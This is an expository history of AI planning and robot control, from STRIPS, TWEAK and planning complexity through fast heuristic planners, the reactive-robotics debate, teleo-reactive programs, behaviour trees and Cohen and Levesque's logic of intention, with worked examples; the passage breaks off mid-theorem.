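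When a robot working with blocks pursues its goals in the wrong order, it wastes only a few moves, because it can reverse every move. In the example of the box and the door, the wrong order leaves the robot permanently stuck.

In 1974 David Warren and Austin Tate wrote planners that replaced Sussman's hack with a general rule, which Chapman calls *promotion*. If one step would destroy something that another step needs, the planner puts the destructive step after the other.

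### Levels of detail

Earl Sacerdoti at SRI tried to settle the important parts of a plan first. His program ABSTRIPS gave each precondition a rank. It first planned as if only the highest-ranked preconditions existed, then added steps to that plan for the others. For a trip through Shakey's building, the top-level plan might contain only the doors to go through. The next level would add steps for opening closed doors, and the level below that would add steps for driving up to the doors. Nilsson, in the foreword to Allen, Hendler and Tate's *Readings in Planning*, recalls that the word "planning" originally meant this approach of solving a simplified problem and using the solution as a guide to the full one.

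Planning in outline first can greatly reduce the search. With five possible actions at each step, a twelve-step plan has about 244 million possible sequences. A planner that first looks for a four-step outline has at most 625 sequences to try. It then fills in two further steps before each of the four, which takes at most 25 tries each time, for a total of at most 725 tries.

This arithmetic assumes that the gaps do not affect one another. If a program treats the closed door as a detail, its outline for the box task is "pick up the box, carry it through". When it fills in the steps from first to last, it comes to the door only after the robot's gripper is full.

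### Steps without an order

Sacerdoti's next planner, NOAH (1975), also planned at different levels of detail, but it left the steps of a plan unordered until a conflict required an order. Researchers call such plans *partial-order* or *nonlinear* plans. NOAH could not undo a bad choice, so it sometimes got stuck. Tate's NONLIN (1976) could backtrack and try another choice.

Chapman came to the subject because he needed a planner as a component of a larger program, and decided to copy NOAH. After four readings of Sacerdoti's work and three failed attempts he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why". He therefore wrote a simpler one, TWEAK, about which he could prove theorems. This is how it solves the Sussman anomaly when it makes the right choice each time:

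| What is wrong with the plan | What TWEAK changes |
|---|---|
| It has no steps, and neither goal is true | Adds "put A on B" and "put B on C", in no order |
| Putting A on B covers B, which must be clear for the robot to put it on C | Orders "put B on C" before "put A on B" |
| A is not clear, because C is on it | Adds "move C to the table" before "put A on B" |
| Putting B on C covers C, which must be clear for the robot to move it to the table | Orders "move C to the table" before "put B on C" |

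In this puzzle the conflicts determine the whole order. If the robot had to build two separate towers in three steps each, the plan would not specify how to interleave the steps for one tower with the steps for the other, so a single plan would represent 20 possible sequences.

To work like this, a planner has to know which facts hold at a given point whatever order the robot later follows. Checking every order is hopeless, since twelve unordered steps have 479,001,600 of them. Chapman's *modal truth criterion* gives the answer without listing them. For facts without variables, *p* must hold at point *s* exactly when both of these conditions are met:

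1. *p* is true at the start, or some step that always comes before *s* adds it.
2. For every step *C* that deletes *p* and could come before *s*, there is a step *W* that adds *p* and always comes between *C* and *s*.

Chapman called *C* a "clobberer" and *W* a "white knight". In the table's first row, for example, B is clear at the start, but "put A on B" could come before "put B on C", and no step would clear B again. The criterion therefore fails, and TWEAK has to add an order. The test only involves groups of three steps, and a twelve-step plan has at most 1,728 of them.

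White knights matter most when a plan still leaves some choices undecided. Suppose the robot opens door D1, then closes some door *x*, then opens *x* again. D1 is open at the end whichever door *x* turns out to be. If *x* is D1, the last step is the white knight that reopens it, and otherwise D1 stays open throughout.

Chapman proved that any plan TWEAK returns is correct, and that if TWEAK reports failure or runs forever, no plan exists. TWEAK is therefore sound and complete, but while it is running, a user cannot tell whether it will ever finish. He also proved, using a problem with an infinite starting state, that no program can decide, for every problem in TWEAK's notation, whether a plan exists. In *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning* (1995), Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian worked out which kinds of planning problem a program can always decide.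 The impossibility arises only when there are infinitely many objects, so it does not affect a robot in a building.

Chapman wrongly thought that swapping "must" and "could" throughout his criterion would give a test for facts that hold in at least one order of the steps. Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, refute this with two unordered steps, one moving block A from the table onto B and one moving it back. If A starts on the table, the robot can carry out these steps in only one order, and A ends on the table. The swapped criterion doesn't take into account whether the robot can carry out the steps, so it wrongly implies that A could end on B. The error does not affect the test for facts that must hold, which TWEAK uses.

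### What makes an operator description sound

TWEAK allowed only simple facts in its descriptions of actions. STRIPS allowed any formula, and this freedom can turn a correct-looking description into a source of false conclusions. Here are two operators for a lamp:

| Operator | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the lamp on | ¬On(lamp) | On(lamp); On(lamp) ∨ At(box, B) |
| Switch the lamp off | On(lamp) | ¬On(lamp) |

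The second formula on the first add list is "the lamp is on or the box is in room B". It is unnecessary but true, since the lamp is on. If the robot switches the lamp on and then off while the box stays in room A, this formula remains in the model because no delete list contains it. Together with ¬On(lamp), it implies that the box is in room B. STRIPS could therefore return "switch the lamp on, switch it off" as a plan for moving the box.

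McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985) reports Vladimir Lifschitz's observation that STRIPS can go wrong if it adds true sentences and does not delete them later. In *On the semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz set out the conditions an operator must satisfy. In every state where the preconditions hold, the robot must be able to perform the action. Afterwards, everything on the add list must be true, and so must every simple fact that was true before and is not on the delete list. Any compound formula on an add list must be true in all possible states. The lamp formula breaks this rule because it is false when the lamp is off and the box is in room A.

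Lifschitz proved that if the initial model is true and every operator meets these conditions, the robot can carry out any plan that STRIPS accepts, and the final model will also be true. The proof goes through the plan one step at a time. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency* contains a version of the proof for the proof checker Isabelle, extended to the notation that planners use today. The theorem assumes that a real lamp lights when a real robot presses the switch, and someone has to test the lamp to establish this.

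### Effects that depend on the state

The effects in a STRIPS operator are the same wherever the robot applies it. But if a robot carries a box into room B, whatever is inside the box goes too. If the model records a room for each of ten small objects, plain STRIPS needs 1,024 versions of the carrying operator, one for each possible set of contents. Edwin Pednault's Action Description Language (ADL), from the late 1980s, needs only one, with the conditional effect

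∀*x* [ if Inside(*x*, box): add At(*x*, B), delete At(*x*, A) ]

Chapman had warned against such extensions. He proved that once effects can depend on the state, checking what must hold in a partly ordered plan becomes intractable, and he took this as a sign that efficient general planning with richer actions was impossible. Kambhampati and Nau reply that a planner does not need a perfect test, because it only has to find one order that works. It can use a stricter test that misses some correct plans while they are still partly ordered, as long as it reaches them later by adding constraints. Their argument removes Chapman's reason for pessimism, but it does not show that planning with richer actions is efficient.

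Meanwhile Raymond Reiter returned to Green's approach of planning by proof, and in 1991 found a compact way to express what actions leave unchanged. He wrote one *successor state axiom* for each kind of changeable fact. For a door that the robot can open and close, it is

∀*a*, *s* [ Open(door, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = open ∨ (Open(door, *s*) ∧ *a* ≠ close) ]

Here do(*a*, *s*) is the situation after action *a* in situation *s*, and ↔ means "exactly when". The door is open after an action exactly when either the action was opening it, or it was already open and the action was not closing it. The prover can now derive that the door stays open when the robot picks up a box, because picking up is neither opening nor closing. In the earlier example with 10 actions and 100 facts, 100 successor state axioms replace the 970 axioms about what stays the same, and they mention only the 30 changes.

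Reiter called his solution simple "(sometimes)" in the paper's title. It requires someone to list everything that can change a fact, so the axiom above is false if the door swings shut when the robot lets go. Lee, Tannock and Sims Williams (1993), in *Logic-based reasoning about actions and plans in artificial intelligence*, distinguish two further difficulties. The *ramification problem* is that an action can have any number of indirect effects, such as everything that shifts when someone moves a desk. The *qualification problem* is that any number of things can prevent an action, such as an aircraft taking off. They consider both manageable in practice, because engineers looking for a fault in the aircraft don't also need to consider the weather.

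Robots give some reason to doubt this. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes two robots that look identical to a planner because both can drive around and pick things up. One has to calibrate its arm before it gets close to any obstacle, while the other has to switch on its camera well before it reaches for an object. Both requirements are local to the task and easy to leave out of the description of "pick up".

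### How hard planning is

Even with a perfect action model, finding a plan can take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a plan exists is *PSPACE-complete* for classical planning with a finite list of true-or-false facts. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a polynomial of the problem's size, such as its square, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that a fast method for planning would yield a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Most computer scientists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

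Time is the difficulty because plans can be extremely long. Suppose a robot has to switch on every lamp in a row, and all of them start off. It can switch on a lamp only if all the lamps to the right of that lamp are on, and doing so turns those lamps off. Only one action is then possible at each step, and the row goes through the binary numbers in order. With 20 lamps and 20 operators, the only way to reach the goal takes 1,048,575 steps. At one step per second, the robot would need about twelve days.

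The memory needed grows much more slowly. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states, so a shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. To check whether a plan of a given length leads from one state to another, the program tries each state as the halfway point and repeats the check on each half. It reaches single actions after only about *n* halvings. At each level it stores a few states and reuses that memory for the next attempt.

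Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computation into planning. His facts describe which symbol is in each position of a computer's memory, and his operators carry out the computer's steps. A plan exists exactly when the computation accepts its input. His translation needs only two positive preconditions and two effects per operator, so limiting operators to that size does not make planning easy.

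He guessed that limiting operators to one effect and a fixed number of preconditions would make planning easier. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, report that a 2014 proof refuted the guess for two preconditions, and that the case of one precondition and one effect is still open. Their computations suggest that this case may be easier. With six facts, no problem of this kind needs more than 39 actions, although there are 64 states. The computation took about two weeks.

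Bylander judged his results "not encouraging" for general planners. Unless PSPACE is easier than almost everyone thinks, they rule out a planner that is sound, complete and fast on every problem. But they concern the hardest problems the notation can express, and a particular robot's tasks may be very different. In the blocks world, the robot can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up, using at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is hard in the worst case, so a designer who accepts a few extra moves avoids most of the difficulty. Aiello and Georgievski also caution that worst-case results may reveal little about the problems that usually occur in a given domain.

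Other assumptions affect the difficulty of planning as much as the operators do. In *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning*, Eiter, Faber and colleagues (2001) point out that planning drops to the easier class of NP-complete problems if the number of steps is fixed in advance. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman used this in the 1990s to turn planning into the problem of satisfying a logical formula, and solved large problems that had defeated specialised planners. Eiter and colleagues also prove that planning becomes harder than PSPACE, under the usual complexity assumptions, when a single plan has to work from every possible starting state and for every outcome of its actions. A robot with an incomplete map faces a problem of this sort.

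### Fast planners

For a long time it was difficult to tell which planners were good, because each research group had its own notation and examples. For the first international planning competition in 1998, Drew McDermott and colleagues designed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the types of action in a domain, and another gives the objects, starting state and goal of a particular problem. This is the action of moving a block to the table:

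```
(:action move-to-table
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
  :effect (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?y)
               (not (on ?x ?y))))
```

The variable ?x is the block that the robot moves, and ?y is the block under it. Effects with "not" serve as a delete list, and PDDL also allows conditional effects like Pednault's. Any planner could now attempt any problem, and a plan validator could check the answers. Since the domain file defines what each action does, the competitions tested how well planners search, not whether the files described any real machine correctly.

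The planners that won usually searched forward from the starting state, guided by an estimate of the distance to the goal. FF ("Fast-Forward"), by Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel, was the most successful automatic planner in the 2000 competition. It estimates this distance by solving a simplified problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. In this *delete relaxation*, a block can be in two places at once, and a block with something on top of it can still be clear.

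The Sussman anomaly is small enough to do by hand. At the start the robot has three possible moves. For each of them, one counts the actions still needed if no later action deletes anything:

| First move | Actions needed if nothing is deleted | Estimate | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to the table | B onto C; A onto B | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | C to the table; B onto C; A onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | B to the table; C to the table; A onto B | 3 | 4 |

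FF would therefore correctly move C to the table. The estimate in the last row is too low because taking B off C undoes one of the goals, but in the simplified problem B is still on C afterwards. Once C is on the table, the same count gives 1 for putting B on C and 2 for putting A on B, so the search correctly puts B on C next. FF needs no special treatment of conflicting goals to solve the puzzle that stopped HACKER.

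The estimate also helps the planner recognize the dead end in the box and door example. If the robot picks up the box while the door is closed, no action can empty its gripper. Even the simplified problem then has no solution, so the planner abandons that state.

FF can compute such an estimate quickly enough to use it on thousands of states because, without deletions, facts only accumulate and no action needs to be repeated. Bylander had shown that checking whether a plan exists is quick in this case if no precondition requires a fact to be false. Finding the shortest plan is still NP-complete, so FF uses a reasonably short one instead. FF first moves greedily towards states with lower estimates. If that fails, it starts again with a slower search that skips no possibilities, so it remains complete.

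Malte Helmert's Fast Downward won the classical track of the 2004 competition, and he published a full description in 2006. The planner replaces groups of true-or-false facts with variables such as "the position of C", and uses the dependencies between these variables to estimate distances. LAMA, which Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal built on Fast Downward, won in 2008. It combines FF's estimate with *landmarks*, facts that every plan must make true at some point. In the Sussman anomaly, "A is clear" is a landmark. LAMA also keeps searching for better plans after finding one.

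The delete relaxation is least useful when actions consume a resource. Suppose a robot has enough charge for one trip and must fetch boxes from two distant rooms, with no charger available. In the relaxed problem, the first trip leaves the battery full, so the planner estimates that a short plan will work when no plan exists. It will not return an invalid plan, because it checks each step against the full action model, but it may search for a long time before establishing that the task is impossible.

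## The dispute over whether robots should plan, 1984–1998

The planners of the mid-1980s were too slow for a robot that shared its rooms with people. STRIPS had taken one to two minutes to plan a few steps in a world of five rooms, and the fast planners of 2000 were still about 15 years away. In *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), David Chapman, who had proved that the planner TWEAK was sound and complete, recalls that in 1985 he and several others independently realized that sensible activity does not require plans, and that plans may not even help.

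The critics thought planning from a stored model was too slow and too brittle. The world can change before the planner has finished, and a single false fact in the model can ruin the plan. In *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, Kaelbling (1987) accepted robots that follow a plan without checking its effects, but only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. Shakey's PLANEX did check the effects of its plan, but only between actions and only against the stored model. If someone pushed a box into Shakey's path while it was moving, only the touch sensors could stop it.

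### Brooks's layers

Most robots of the time sensed, updated their model, planned and acted, in that fixed order. Rodney Brooks at MIT divided the controller by behaviour instead. In his *subsumption architecture* of 1986, each layer connects sensors to motors. The lowest layer might keep the robot away from obstacles, the next make it wander, and a third steer it towards something. A higher layer can override signals in a lower one, but the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails or has nothing to do. Adding layers therefore doesn't slow the robot's reaction to obstacles.

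Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes a robot called Herbert that collected drinks cans in the laboratory's offices. A laser system found can-shaped objects and steered the robot until its arm was in front of one. The arm's controller began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the laser system. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself.

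PLANEX did something similar when it skipped a step that someone else had already done, but it needed a plan and a list of facts. Brooks thought that a robot could usually look instead of remembering, because "the world is its own best model". But *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of his ideas, quotes his clarification that a robot may have partial models of the world, though no explicit representation of its goals.

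It was harder to give Herbert a new goal than to give Shakey one. Shakey's users could type in a different sentence and STRIPS would look for a different plan, but someone would have had to redesign Herbert's behaviours to make it fetch cups from one particular room.

### Pengi

Philip Agre and Chapman tested their ideas on the video game Pengo. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks and make them slide. A planner would have to predict where each bee and block would be several moves ahead, and a bee that turned the other way would spoil the plan.

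Agre and Chapman (1987) presented *Pengi*, a program that played a video game without plans or an explicit model of the world. Its visual system placed markers on a few important things in the picture, and a fixed circuit chose the next move. The program represented things by their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me". If another bee took over the chase, the program reacted the same way, without having to identify which bee it was.

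Pengi was good only at Pengo. Chapman admits that it did not improve with practice and could not cope with some kinds of new situations, but he attributes these faults to the program rather than the approach.

### Reactions worked out in advance

Agre, Chapman and Brooks designed their machines' reactions by hand, but Marcel Schoppers wanted a planner to produce them. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), he proposed giving the planner a goal but no starting state. The planner would return a *universal plan*, which specifies an action for every situation. Researchers now usually call such a plan a *policy*.

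His test problem was a robot arm that has to build a tower of blocks on a table where a baby is playing. The baby might knock the tower over, take a block out of the robot's hand or throw blocks at it. The robot is not allowed to touch the baby, take blocks back from it or put anything out of its reach. A fixed sequence of steps is therefore unlikely to get the tower built.

Schoppers's later patent, *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method*, shows part of the plan for putting A on B. The final action is to lower the arm, which works if B is clear, the robot is holding A, and the arm is over B. Each of these conditions has its own branch, with an action that achieves it and the conditions for that action. In every cycle, the robot senses its surroundings and follows the unmet conditions down the tree until it finds an action it can do. If the baby takes A and then drops it, the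 robot is no longer holding A, so the next cycle leads to the branch for picking A up. Additional rules settle conflicts between goals, for example by requiring the robot to put B on C before it puts A on B.

Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling at SRI also had the reasoning done before the robot runs. They defined what the internal state of their *situated automata* indicates about the world. A wire carries the information that *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the wire is on. The designer uses logic to prove that this condition is met, then builds the circuit, so the machine itself stores no sentence about *p* and derives nothing.

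Suppose a wire switches on when the robot opens a door and off when the robot closes it. If nobody else can move the door, the wire, when on, carries the information that the door is open. If a person can also shut the door, the wire can be on while the door is closed, so the same circuit no longer carries that information. The designer's proof therefore depends on a true description of the surroundings, just as a planner's proof does.

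Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes Kaelbling's language GAPPS, in which the programmer writes rules that reduce the robot's goals to simpler ones. A compiler applies these rules until it reaches single actions. For the box and the door, one rule might be "to get the box into B, carry it if the robot is holding it and the door is open". Other rules would describe how to achieve those two conditions. The compiler turns the result into a circuit that selects an action based on the current inputs, so the robot doesn't reason about goals when it runs.

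### The counting objection

Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that a complete set of reactions would usually be too large to build. If a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, it can meet 2ⁿ situations. If it has two possible actions in each, there are 2^(2ⁿ) policies. Two sensors allow 16 policies, and five allow more than four billion.

Ginsberg then counted circuits. A gate with two inputs and one output can be of 16 types. In a circuit of *g* gates, each of the 2*g* gate inputs, and the output that selects the action, takes its signal from one of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. There are therefore at most

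16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

circuits of that size. Each circuit computes only one policy, so to cover all the policies this number must be at least about 2^(2ⁿ). Taking logarithms of both sides gives

4*g* + (2*g* + 1) log₂(*g* + *n*) ≥ 2ⁿ

Solving this for *g* gives about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors, 15 billion for 40 and 10 quadrillion for 60. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates a typical policy needs grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Approximate policies have the same problem, because even a circuit that determines only whether to act has two possible outputs.

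The calculation applies to policies picked at random, and a useful policy might be much simpler than most. Ginsberg accepted this but thought Schoppers had to show that useful policies were simpler. He doubted that even the baby problem had a simple solution. A person whose first block kept disappearing might carry both blocks to the target together, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice could depend on whose baby it was. He also saw a loophole in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's design, which allows any amount of computation between the raw sensors and the circuit that selects actions, so a planner could be hidden there.

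Chapman replied that the argument applies to any function of *n* inputs, so it would also show that seeing is impossible, because a picture has so many pixels. Vision works because pictures are not random, and Chapman expected that activity would not be random either. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill later developed formal tools for describing this kind of structure, including the conventions that agents maintain.

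Ginsberg had suggested a puzzle that he thought would defeat the approach: stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The puzzle has more than 362,880 situations to provide for. In one day, Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown. Blockhead's central circuit has 152 gates, and he ran the program on a problem with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements.

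Blockhead needs so few because it never represents the whole arrangement. It puts one marker on the block it has to copy and another on a loose block with the same letter. A third marker moves to the top of any pile on that loose block. The program moves the pile to the table one block at a time, adds the freed block to the copy, moves the first marker up one block, and repeats. The circuit needs no separate reactions for the blocks in the pile because their identities don't affect the procedure.

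Blockhead's success refutes the claim about the fruitcake puzzle, but the puzzle is a favourable case. Blockhead can always put an unwanted block on the table, so no move leaves it stuck. It also reads the positions of the blocks directly from the simulator, and its visual system can find a block with a given letter in a single operation. Its markers are a form of memory, which Ginsberg's definition of a universal plan excludes. Chapman himself called both the program and the problem trivial.

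Schoppers defended universal plans in their original form. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) treated them as stored answers that take up more memory but save time when the robot has to act. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), Schoppers calculated how much memory they need. With *N* blocks there are roughly *N*ᴺ states, but the size of his plans grows only as *N*³. Going from 10 blocks to 20 multiplies the number of states by about 10¹⁶ and the size of the plan by about eight. The plans grow more slowly because they use variables, so one rule for clearing a block *x* applies to every block.

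### Small, fast and complete

Both sides could point to examples, but neither had a general theorem. Jonsson and Bäckström supplied one in 1996 in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*. They called a policy complete if it reaches the goal from every state from which the goal is reachable. They proved that some planning problems have no complete policy that is both small and fast, meaning that its size and the time it takes to make each decision grow no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on P and NP, does not collapse to its second level.

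Their proof turns satisfiability problems into planning problems. For each number of variables, the actions and the goal are fixed, and the starting state encodes a logical formula. The robot sets each variable to true or false, then marks the parts of the formula that those values satisfy. It can reach the goal exactly when some choice of values satisfies the whole formula. A small, fast and complete policy would therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem of that size, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

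A complete policy always exists if it is allowed to be either very large or very slow. An enormous table can hold the right action for every state and still allow fast lookup. A small program can instead compute a shortest plan from the current state, carry out the first action, and repeat, although each decision may take very long. A robot that replans after every step is therefore also following a universal plan.

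A robot that replans after every action can fail even with a sound planner if its plans are not the shortest possible. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell, which it can do at any time, and there is a lamp nearby. When the lamp is on, the planner returns "switch off the lamp, ring the bell". When the lamp is off, it returns "switch on the lamp, ring the bell". Both plans reach the goal, but the robot carries out only the first step before replanning, so it switches the lamp on and off forever and never rings the bell. Shakey would have run the same risk if it had replanned after every action, because its planner, STRIPS, sometimes included pointless steps.

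The theorem shows that Ginsberg's worry was justified for planning in general, while Blockhead and Schoppers's calculation show that it does not apply to every kind of task. Jonsson and Bäckström also report Bart Selman's result that, under a similar assumption, even the blocks world has goals for which no small, fast policy always takes the fewest moves. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because it does not look for the shortest solution.

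### Skills, a sequencer and a planner

Many robot builders combined the two approaches. At Yale in the late 1980s, James Firby wrote *reactive action packages*, or RAPs. Each package contains a test for whether a task is done, several methods for doing it, and the circumstances in which each method applies. The program picks a suitable method, tries it and runs the test. If the task is not done, the program chooses again. A package for opening a door might include pushing it, turning the handle and asking someone for help.

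RAPs became the middle part of *three-layer architectures*, which a planner completes from above and fast reactions from below:

| Layer | What it does | In the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Works out a rough plan from a stored model | Open the door, pick up the box, carry it to B |
| Sequencer | Selects skills for each step and handles routine failures | Try the handle again if the door stays shut |
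| Skills | Connect sensors to motors continuously | Steer around a chair on the way |

By the mid-1990s, the developers of the robot control system 3T had used all or part of it on more than half a dozen very different robots. The Procedural Reasoning System combined stored procedures with explicit beliefs and goals. McDermott's *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (1992) described a simulated robot that started with a ready-made reactive plan while a planner tried to improve it.

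In such hybrids, each part reduces the demands on the other. The planner can spend a minute on the next errand if the skills keep the robot from hitting anything in the meantime, and the skills do not have to look ahead if the planner has checked that the robot can still reach its goal after each step. Chapman overlooked how much this would help when he predicted that hybrids would "combine the worst features of both approaches". He expected that planning would still take too much computation and that reactions would still be too short-sighted.

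Foresight matters most when a step is irreversible, as in the box task when the robot has no action for putting the box down. Either a planner or a designer must then foresee the dead end. The critics were right that a moving robot cannot wait for a planner and that much competent behaviour needs no plan, but their best demonstrations involved tasks in which the robot could usually recover from a wrong move. Their wider claim that intelligent activity needs no model of the world remained disputed, and a theorem from the 2020s about capable agents is directly relevant to it.

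In *Situated Action* (1993), Vera and Simon argued against the claim that planning and internal representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. Simon had helped write GPS more than thirty years earlier.

### A program that must reach its goal

Nilsson, who had worked on STRIPS, devised a notation in which a plan is itself a set of reactions. A *teleo-reactive program* is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. The robot always performs the action of the first rule whose condition is true.

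Suppose the robot in the box example can also put the box down and go through an open door without it. This program then gets the box from A to B:

| Rule | Condition | Action | Leads to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The box is in B | Do nothing | Goal reached |
| 2 | The robot is holding the box and the door is open | Carry the box to B | 1 |
| 3 | The robot is in A and the door is open | Pick up the box | 2 |
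| 4 | The door is open | Go to A | 3 |
| 5 | The gripper is empty | Open the door | 3 or 4 |
| 6 | Always true | Put the box down | 5 |

The order of the rules matters because rule 6 applies only if all the conditions above it are false, which happens when the robot is holding the box in front of a closed door. The robot then puts the box down, opens the door, picks the box up again and carries it through.

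The program has the *regression property*: each rule's action, except the first's, leads to a condition higher in the list. It is also *complete* in Nilsson's sense, because at least one condition is true in every state. He calls a program with both properties *universal*, and such a program always reaches its goal if sensing and execution work correctly. Some rule always applies, and each completed action makes a higher condition true, so a program with six rules needs at most five actions. Without rule 6, the program would keep the regression property but lose completeness, and the robot would stand in front of the closed door forever.

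Nilsson adds that occasional errors only delay a universal program, as long as the actions usually have their normal effects. If someone closes the door while the robot is reaching for the box, rule 5 applies again. But the program would fail with the door that has a spring, because it is universal only according to a false action model. The robot would keep opening the door and never get the box through.

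PLANEX used much the same rule when it looked for the true kernel closest to the goal. Nilsson's main change was to have the robot evaluate all conditions continuously, including while it acts. An action such as "drive forward" lasts until another rule takes over. He wrote a navigation program with three rules: if the robot is at the destination, it does nothing; if it is facing the destination, it drives forward; otherwise, it turns. The destination is a variable, so the same rules work for any place, and the destination can change while the robot is driving.

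Nilsson's group used such programs to make a real robot follow walls and corridors. The robot kept going despite occasional extreme errors in its distance sensors and people's deliberate attempts to confuse it. This robustness also meant that a program with mistakes often worked rather well, so the mistakes could go unnoticed until someone used it as part of a larger program.

Continuous checking also takes a lot of computation, much of it on conditions that are irrelevant at the time. Nilsson thought this was justified for the middle level of a robot's control system. He expected people to write most of the programs, but a planner that works backward from a goal also produces conditions linked in this way. If none of them is true in the robot's current situation, the planner can resume its search and add more. Clark and Robinson later extended the language and used it on a two-armed Baxter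 robot that built block towers while a person helped or hindered it.

### Behaviour trees

Video game developers began using *behaviour trees* to control characters in the 2000s, and robot builders adopted them in the following decade. The program runs through the tree many times a second, starting at the root. Each part of the tree returns success, failure or running. A *sequence* runs its parts in order until one fails, and a *fallback* tries its parts in order until one succeeds or is still running. To turn the box program into a behaviour tree, a programmer makes each of its six rules a sequence of a condition and an action, then puts the sequences under a fallback. If the program rechecks the conditions on every pass, the robot responds to changes just as Nilsson's would.

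Programmers can move a branch for opening doors from one tree to another, which makes large programs easier to write and change. But the notation does not require the regression property, so two branches can keep undoing each other's work without the tree reporting an error. The designer still has to establish, by proof or by testing, that the tree's actions lead to the goal.

Nav2, the main navigation software for ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2), uses a behaviour tree to coordinate its planner with the programs that drive the robot. Its standard tree requests a new route about once a second while the robot is moving. If the robot gets stuck, other branches make it clear its obstacle map, turn on the spot, wait or back up before trying again.

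## Logics of belief, goal and intention, 1987–2020

From the late 1980s, researchers looked for a general way to decide how firmly a robot should hold to a goal. A robot that makes a new plan after every step can dither, like the one that kept switching a lamp on and off and never rang its bell, while one that never reconsiders may carry on with a plan long after it has become pointless. The researchers wrote logics that describe what an agent believes, wants and intends, and built control programs around the same three notions.

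### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are commitments to partial plans, and that people need them because they have limited time to think. Someone who intends to take a train to Boston on Tuesday must then settle further questions, such as how to get to the station. The intention rules out dinner at home that evening without the traveller having to weigh its merits. It also persists through setbacks, so if no taxi comes, the traveller looks for a bus. A desire has none of these effects, so the traveller can want both the trip and the dinner but cannot sensibly intend both.

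Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned this into a design for computer agents. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes how the agent discards new options that conflict with its existing plans, unless they look important enough to trigger an override. A robot carrying a parcel would ignore a request to sweep another corridor but respond to a fire alarm.

### Goals that last

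*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalized the idea of commitment in logic. Cohen and Levesque offered their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximate theory of human action. A designer was supposed to build a robot that satisfied the formulas, not one that reasoned with them.

In their logic, a possible world is a complete history, a single sequence of events running from the past into the future. An agent believes something if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. From these worlds the agent chooses some, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. Two signs from temporal logic, the logic of conditions over time, describe the future: ◇*p* means that *p* is true now or at some later time, and □*p* means that *p* is true from now on. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*,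 restates the main definitions, which look like this with the agent's name left out:

| Expression | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| LATER *p* | ¬*p* ∧ ◇*p* | *p* is false now and will be true |
| A-GOAL *p* (achievement goal) | GOAL(LATER *p*) ∧ BEL ¬*p* | The agent wants *p* to become true and believes that it is false now |
| P-GOAL *p* (persistent goal) | A-GOAL *p* ∧ BEFORE(BEL *p* ∨ BEL □¬*p*, ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)) | The agent also keeps the goal until it believes that *p* is true or will never be true |

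BEFORE(*q*, *r*) means that if *r* ever becomes true, *q* has become true by then. Suppose a robot has to bring a parcel from room A to the front desk, and its persistent goal *p* is "the parcel is at the desk". The robot may stop only if it believes that the parcel is there or never will be. Cohen and Levesque called this commitment "fanatical". They also defined a milder kind, in which the robot may also stop if it believes that an escape clause, such as "the office still wants the parcel", no longer holds.

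An intention to do something is a persistent goal with an extra requirement. The agent must be committed to having done the action immediately after believing that it was about to do it:

INTEND *a* = P-GOAL( DONE( (BEL HAPPENS *a*)? ; *a* ) )

The question mark tests whether a condition holds, and the semicolon means "then". The requirement excludes success by luck. If the robot knocks the parcel onto a passing trolley and someone wheels the trolley to the desk, the robot has not carried out its intention to deliver the parcel, even though the parcel has arrived.

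### A theorem that succeeds too easily

Cohen and Levesque proved that persistence leads to success under certain conditions:

P-GOAL *p* ∧ □(BEL *p* → *p*) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL □¬*p*, ¬GOAL(LATER *p*)) → ◇*p*

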